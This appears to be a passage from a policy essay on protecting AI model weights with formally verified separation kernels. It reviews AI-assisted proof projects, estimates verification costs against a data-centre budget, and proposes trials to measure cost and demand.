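In December 2025, Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* that AI would make formal verification cheap enough for ordinary software. A language model's mistakes in writing a proof are tolerable because the proof checker rejects every invalid step and the model can try again. Within a year, several projects had shown that this approach works on a large scale.

The one closest to a separation kernel is a proof about xv6, a small Unix-like teaching system from MIT. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe verifying its 6,657 lines of C and assembly code with AI agents, mostly Claude Code. The work took 102 days, including building the proof framework. If both researchers worked on it full time, they spent a little over half a person-year, about one thirty-fifth of the 20 person-years spent on seL4. The proof is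 1.6 million lines long, or about 240 lines for each line of the kernel, compared with about 24 for the original seL4 proof.

The proof also covers xv6 running on several cores, letting a disk controller use DMA, and taking interrupts while the kernel is running, all of which seL4's proofs still leave out. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified the compiled program against a detailed model of a RISC-V computer, so they don't have to trust the compiler. They found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it, and another in the official RISC-V model. Unlike seL4, xv6 wasn't designed with verification in mind.

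The main theorem describes what the system may print on its console. If a user types a command to print "hello world", for example, the system can print only that or one of a list of errors. Proving this required showing that the kernel sets up page tables correctly, survives power failures and keeps hostile programs from corrupting it.

The theorem doesn't establish noninterference, the most important property for protecting model weights, so it doesn't rule out one program leaking data to another. It also doesn't guarantee that the system ever makes progress. The comparison with seL4 therefore somewhat overstates what the AI agents achieved. Both researchers also had years of experience verifying systems, and Kaashoek was one of xv6's original developers.

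People still did a lot of the thinking. Kaashoek and Zeldovich laid out the overall plan in detail and helped design the specifications and the layers of the proof. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper. They had to check that the theorem matched what they meant, but they didn't have to read the proofs.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a broader project, carried out with the verification company Theorem, that proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Zeldovich also took part. The researchers started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude then proved that no input up to a certain size could cause a crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239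 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 such tests, for inputs under 64 megabytes and a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or about 750,000 per test.

Using existing tests saved most of the specification work, because "this program never crashes" means the same thing for every library. But a guard that never crashes could still let the weights through, and a test covers only the parts of a library that it calls.

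AI hosts mostly use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete 64-bit x86 program running as a Linux process. Leip's team combined AI models with expert guidance. The proof concerns an application and not the kernel beneath it, but an x86 kernel proof would need a similar instruction model.

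How much human help an AI needs depends partly on whether someone has already stated the problem precisely. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (2026), Traytel asked Claude to formalise a recent theorem in financial mathematics, a field Traytel knew little about. In three weeks, on a subscription plan, Claude wrote over 100,000 lines in Isabelle, the proof assistant used for seL4. Traytel mostly just encouraged it to continue. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes 13 million lines that Claude wrote in 11 days, also largely by itself. In both cases, mathematicians had already written down the theorem and a proof.

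Software rarely comes with a formal specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications and choosing the right model of the system. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but the xv6 project supports their claim. A separation kernel is easier to specify than most software because researchers have already defined noninterference precisely. The guard is harder to specify because nobody has formally defined what it means for an answer to contain no hidden weights.

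Proofs that take less work could also ease the problem of frozen versions. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have already moved their whole development from one proof assistant, Rocq, to another, Lean, which would once have been a major project. If AI agents can repair a proof within days of a change, a company could update a proved kernel about as often as an ordinary one. Certification won't speed up nearly as much, because evaluators still have to inspect designs, visit sites and test real hardware. Agents also can't prove much about an accelerator whose manufacturer keeps the firmware and the hardware's behaviour secret.

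### Whether an AI lab is more like an army or a cloud company

Like a defence buyer, an AI company expects attacks from states, and it can't undo the theft of its weights. Governments may also begin to demand evidence of security, as the US government did with C2. The Illinois law that takes effect in January 2027 is an early step in that direction.

In its daily work, though, an AI company is much more like AWS. It runs thousands of nearly identical servers, employs its own systems engineers and changes its software constantly. It would be protecting its own property, so it wouldn't need a certificate to convince a customer. It also doesn't need a kernel that runs every old application, since the trusted partitions have only a few jobs.

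Most AI companies differ from AWS mainly in that they buy accelerators from NVIDIA or rent them from a cloud provider, so they can't redesign the chip and the kernel together. Google is an exception because it designs accelerators, builds servers and trains models. The others would have to negotiate with their suppliers, for example by asking Amazon to extend the Nitro Isolation Engine to instances with accelerators. A large AI company has far more influence over its suppliers than a bank buying secure PCs had in 2008, because it may spend billions of dollars with each of them.

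### The bill beside a data-centre budget

Suppose that a large AI data centre costs $40 billion, including its chips, and that the trusted software on each host has 50,000 lines. That is enough for a separation kernel, an IOMMU driver, support for the server's circuit board, and the key-release, loading and guard partitions. The company develops this software once and installs it on every host.

| Item | Assumption | Cost | Share of budget |
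|---|---|---|---|
| Certified software | $1,000 a line | $50 million | 0.13% |
| Recertification for two later server designs | Half the first cost each time | $50 million | 0.13% |
| Proved software, using AI agents | Ten times the xv6 effort per line, at $500,000 a person-year | $21 million | 0.05% |
| Accelerators running 1% slower | Loses 1% of what the data centre can do | $400 million | 1% |

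The factor of ten in the third row allows for a noninterference proof, a more complicated processor and the cost of running the AI. That factor is a guess, but even if it were 100, the proof would cost about half a percent of the budget. The estimate leaves out the accelerator driver, which stays in an untrusted partition. Certifying the 6.35 million lines of AMD's driver at the same rate would cost more than $6 billion.

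The cost of the kernel is therefore not a serious obstacle. Lost speed or delay could easily cost more. If the data centre loses its value evenly over five years, leaving it idle for a month while a laboratory finishes certifying the kernel would waste about $670 million. No company would wait for that. It would run an uncertified version in the meantime, and might be installing the next generation of accelerators by the time the certificate arrived.

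### Measuring the cost and the demand

Several AI companies could jointly invite bids to build a partitioned host on a current server, at a fixed price and by a fixed date. They should ask for one price for a host with a certificate and another for a host with a proof. If vendors offered to deliver within a year for tens of millions of dollars, cost and delay would no longer explain why these products stayed in defence and aviation. If nobody bid, or every bid excluded the accelerators, the obstacle would be access to hardware.

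The proof needs a separate trial. A team could use AI agents to prove noninterference for a multicore kernel that controls an IOMMU on an x86 or Arm server, and record the hours people spent and the computing bill. The team should then move the kernel to the next server model and measure how long the proof takes to repair. A few days would suit an AI company's pace of change, but a year would leave the company with the same problem Digital had.

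The role of demand is harder to test without a government. The lack of a legal requirement would look like the main reason no products exist today if a state made developers of the most capable models show that research software can't reach the weights, and products appeared within a few years. Companies might instead build their own kernels and show them to nobody, as cloud and chip companies have mostly done. The rule would then have to specify what evidence outsiders are allowed to see.
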